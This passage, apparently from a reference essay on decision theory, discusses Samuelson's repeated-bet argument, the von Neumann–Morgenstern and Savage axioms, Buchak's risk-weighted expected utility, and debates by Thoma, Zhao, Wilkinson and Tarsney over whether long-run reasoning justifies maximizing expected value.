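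To see why, suppose the person has already taken 99 bets. Whatever the result, they would rather not take another at their new level of wealth, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. The same reasoning shows that they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The condition about wealth is essential. Economists usually explain caution about money by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, gives the example of someone with $100 whose utility is the square root of their wealth. Refusing the bet gives them a utility of 10, and accepting it gives an expected utility of 8.66, so they refuse. But they would accept if they had more than $112.50, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

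Someone who refuses the bet at every level of wealth must be extremely cautious. Let the utility of the last $100 they own be one unit. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $200 adds at most one unit, and the second $100 of that gain adds at most half a unit. They would still refuse the bet after gaining the $200, so the next $200 adds at most half a unit, the $200 after that at most a quarter, and so on. All possible winnings add at most two units, while losing $200 takes away at least two. This person would therefore refuse any 50-50 bet that risked $200, even if the prize were a billion dollars. The economist Matthew Rabin used such results to argue that expected utility cannot explain ordinary caution about small sums. The psychologist Lola Lopes considered the colleague's preferences so sensible that she counted them among the strongest arguments against expected utility.

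Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended Samuelson in 1983 by deriving his conclusion from a few general principles that they thought nobody could reasonably reject. Stefánsson rejects one of them, which he calls Event-Wise Dominance. Under this principle, someone who divides the possibilities into events and prefers the same option given each event should prefer that option overall. In Samuelson's proof, the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses, and the colleague would rather not add a hundredth bet whatever those results are.

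Stefánsson illustrates his objection with a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 34 | Tickets 35 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $3,500 | $0 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is known to be between 1 and 34, B pays $2,400 for certain, and a cautious person may prefer it to A, which has a small risk of paying nothing. If the ticket is above 34, both options pay nothing. Event-Wise Dominance therefore requires this person to choose B before the draw. Yet they may reasonably prefer A then, because both options will probably pay nothing, and A offers a 33% chance of $3,500 against B's 34% chance of $2,400.

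A weaker principle compares options only in states where nothing remains uncertain. The colleague doesn't violate it, because adding the hundredth bet leaves him better off in every state where that bet wins. Stefánsson concludes that Samuelson's argument assumes what it needs to prove against anyone who thinks this kind of caution is rational. Someone who finds Event-Wise Dominance compelling can still accept the argument.

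Experiments confirm that many people share the colleague's attitude, and that it depends on how the choice is described. Gideon Keren and Willem Wagenaar (1987) found that some typical departures from expected utility became weaker when participants imagined playing a gamble repeatedly. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler (1999) found that people were more willing to accept a series of bets after seeing the probabilities of its possible totals. They also found that university employees put more of their retirement savings into shares when shown long-term returns instead of annual ones. These results suggest that people often misjudge the likely results of a series of bets, but the experiments cannot show whether refusing a single bet is rational.

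### Axioms in place of repetition

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defended expected utility without relying on repetition. They assumed that a person's preferences among lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities, meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. If they rank B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The last condition, called independence, is that if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is the same.

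Utility can be measured on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome in a lottery between the best and the worst that the person considers exactly as good. If the best outcome is £1,000, the worst is nothing, and someone is indifferent between £100 and a 25% chance of £1,000, then £100 has a utility of 0.25.

Independence allows the person to replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome. Any lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to

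p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ... + pₖuₖ

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the outcomes and u₁ to uₖ are their utilities. This sum is the lottery's expected utility. Comparing two lotteries is now like choosing between Peirce's packs, which offered the same prizes and differed only in the share of red cards. The person should take the higher chance, even if they will choose only once.

L. J. Savage extended the approach in 1954 to choices without known probabilities. He inferred a person's probabilities from their bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. If a person's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility scale, fits them. The encyclopedia notes that Savage had to assume some very strange options, such as an act that would bring bliss to everyone even if a meteor had wiped out humanity.

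The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that people who violate them can lose something needlessly. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they start with C, they will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back. Schwarz points out in his textbook that a person who foresaw the whole sequence would not go along with it, but he also describes a different sequence of offers in which even this person pays a penny for nothing. Critics of expected utility mostly accept this argument about circular preferences and object instead to independence, the axiom that the choice between the numbered tickets calls into question.

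The axioms justify less than the long-run argument was meant to. They require a person to maximize expected utility but leave open how utility depends on money or lives. The person in the earlier example would take £100 over a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble has twice the expected value. Tarsney notes that the axioms do not even require a rescuer to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. They also support minimizing expected squared error in estimating the parcel's weight only if squared error matches how the clerk would rank risky options.

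### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that people may rationally care about how an option's outcomes are spread out, as well as about how good each one is. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she proposes a rule that starts with the worst outcome and adds the improvements above it, giving less weight to improvements that are less certain. If the utilities in order from worst to best are u₁ to uₖ, the value of an option is

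u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + ... + r(Pₖ)(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)

where Pⱼ is the probability of getting at least uⱼ, and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses r(p) = p² to represent a cautious person. This function has a simple interpretation, because p² is the chance that two independent plays both reach a given level. The value of an option is therefore the average result of the worse of two plays.

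The table applies this rule to Samuelson's bet for someone whose utility is proportional to money.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Chance of a net loss | Value when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | 25% | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | 12.5% | $9.40 |
| 10 | $500 | 17% | $236 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.04% | $4,155 |

Someone following Buchak's rule could therefore refuse one bet and accept a hundred, as Samuelson's colleague did, even if money doesn't lose value for them as they get richer. The value of each additional bet depends on the others, because they reduce the chance that bad luck in one will determine the overall result.

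### Whether a lifetime of choices is a long run

Thoma uses this dependence to argue that Buchak's theory offers no real alternative to expected utility. Suppose Samuelson offers the bet once a day for a hundred days, and the colleague learns the results only at the end. If he decides by predicting his later choices, he will see that he would refuse the last bet, since it would then stand alone. He will therefore also refuse the one before it, and by the same reasoning all the others. He thus gives up a series that he values at $4,155, and he would pay almost that much to force himself to accept every bet. If he instead makes the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it, he will accept them all. Philosophers call this policy resolute choice, and many critics of expected utility endorse it.

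Thoma argues that because most people take small risks all their lives, a resolute person should treat a single bet as one of a long series. On that view, Samuelson's colleague was wrong to refuse even one bet, and Buchak's theory gives nearly the same advice as expected utility whenever the stakes are small. Buchak could reply that people may consider their choices over whatever period they like, but Thoma objects that the theory would then give little guidance. In her example, a commuter chooses between cycling, which always takes the same time, and an unreliable train, and the utilities are the same as in Samuelson's bet. The commuter will cycle if she plans two journeys together but take the train if she plans three.

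Zhao makes a similar argument about moral choices in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. An official must respond to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One treatment has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one, while another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second if they faced the choice once. But across 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the first would save 50,000 people on average, while always choosing the second would save 40,000. The first would have only a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people than the second.

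Zhao does not need the same choice to recur, because he uses a theorem by the economist Stephen Ross about series of different gambles, each with a positive expected value. Anyone who maximizes expected utility will accept a long enough series, provided the gambles are independent, no single one swamps the others, and the person's utility does not fall exponentially as losses grow. The last condition excludes, for example, a utility of −e^(−aX) for a total gain of X, where a is a positive constant. The expected utility of n identical bets is then −mⁿ, where m is the average of e^(−aX) for one bet. If m is greater than 1, someone with this utility refuses any number of these bets, including just one.

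Zhao moves from the series to a single choice by relying on resolute choice and on the idea that people should follow the rule they would want everyone to follow. The second idea resembles Peirce's appeal to the community and faces a similar objection, because one official cannot control what others do and may prefer the safe treatment whatever they choose. Zhao answers that this official would be claiming an exemption from a rule he wants everyone else to obey.

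Zhao concedes that the argument from resolute choice has exceptions. Someone near the end of their life may have too few decisions left for it to apply, and one decision may have higher stakes than all the others combined. An old official and a young one could therefore have different duties in the same outbreak. He suggests that anyone who finds this absurd should perhaps conclude that caution was never justified.

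Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that the exceptions are too many and too important to set aside. His main example is a donor with $50 who must choose between two charities. One will cure one person of blindness. The other will lobby for better sanitation, with a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases of blindness, for an expected 1.01 cases. Suppose the donor's utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of people who benefit. The certain cure then has a utility of 0.69, and lobbying has an expected utility of only 0.05. If the donor makes the same choice 10,000 times, lobbying has the higher expected utility, but only by 9.22 to 9.21. Wilkinson calculates that lobbying needs at least 5,060 repetitions to come out ahead, or more than 2,540 if utility is a square root function, and few people donate that often.

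The number of repetitions needed depends mainly on how large the expected advantage is compared with the risk. If a gamble has an expected advantage of d over a certain alternative, and its result has a standard deviation of s, someone who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² will switch to the gamble after roughly

(s/d)²/π

repetitions. That is three for Samuelson's bet and eight for the disease, but about 321,000 for the donation. The long-run argument is therefore strong for someone who refuses many favourable small bets, but weak for someone who prefers a certain benefit to a rare one that is barely better on average.

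Other risky choices can take the place of exact repetitions of a decision. Wilkinson finds that a cautious person who will face enough of them will often judge even a unique decision by expected value. But for any given number of later choices, some decision has stakes so high that the person will still prefer the safer option. He mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to breed new kinds of wheat as examples. Theories that agree about everyday choices, such as how to commute or what to eat for lunch, may disagree about these high-stakes decisions, where the right answer matters most. If two options have the same expected value, a cautious person can keep choosing the safer one however often the choice recurs.

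### Very small chances of very large benefits

Maximizing expected value leads to the strangest choices when most of an option's value comes from an unlikely outcome. In another of Zhao's examples, a donor offers either to vaccinate ten children or to toss a coin until it lands tails. He will pay for one child if the first tails comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds half a child to the expected number, so the total is infinite. Even if only about ten million children need the vaccine, the expected number is 12.5. Yet if he tosses the coin, there is a 94% chance that he will pay for fewer than ten.

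Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, would treat extremely small probabilities as zero, and long-run results support this policy in some series of choices. Suppose someone can pay £1 for a 1 in 1,024 chance of £2,048, then £1 for half that chance of twice the prize, and so on without end. Each bet has an expected profit of £1. But the chance of ever winning is less than 1 in 500, so almost everyone who accepts every bet loses £1 each time. The repaired long-run argument does not apply here because the prizes grow too quickly.

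Ignoring small probabilities causes its own problems. Appleby notes that every sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and one is certain to occur. Someone who dismissed every event that unlikely would have to dismiss every possible result. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death once will probably be unharmed, but someone who takes such a risk a million times has a 63% chance of dying. As with Buchak's theory, the rule's advice depends on whether the person considers risks one at a time or together.

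Tarsney proposes to rely only on stochastic dominance, which requires neither repetition nor a cut-off for small probabilities. But it seems too weak to settle ordinary choices. Zhao describes a rescuer who can either save four of ten trapped hikers for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten and otherwise save no one. Neither option dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one hiker and the second is more likely to save more than four.

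This changes if the rescuer cares about the total number of lives saved in the world and is uncertain how many lives others will save. Her choice then affects the chance of reaching each possible total. Suppose her uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with an exponential tail on each side. If its standard deviation is at least 18 lives, the gamble gives her a higher chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates. A one in a million chance of saving five million people has the same expected number of lives saved as the gamble, but it dominates only if the standard deviation is more than about 15 million. Tarsney's theorems generalize this pattern, so his rule supports expected value in many ordinary choices and leaves people free to refuse extreme long shots.

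The result depends on the shape of the background uncertainty. If that uncertainty were normally distributed, with thinner tails, the gamble with the hikers would never dominate, however wide the distribution. A rescuer who cares only about these ten hikers has no background uncertainty to consider, so stochastic dominance permits her to choose either option.
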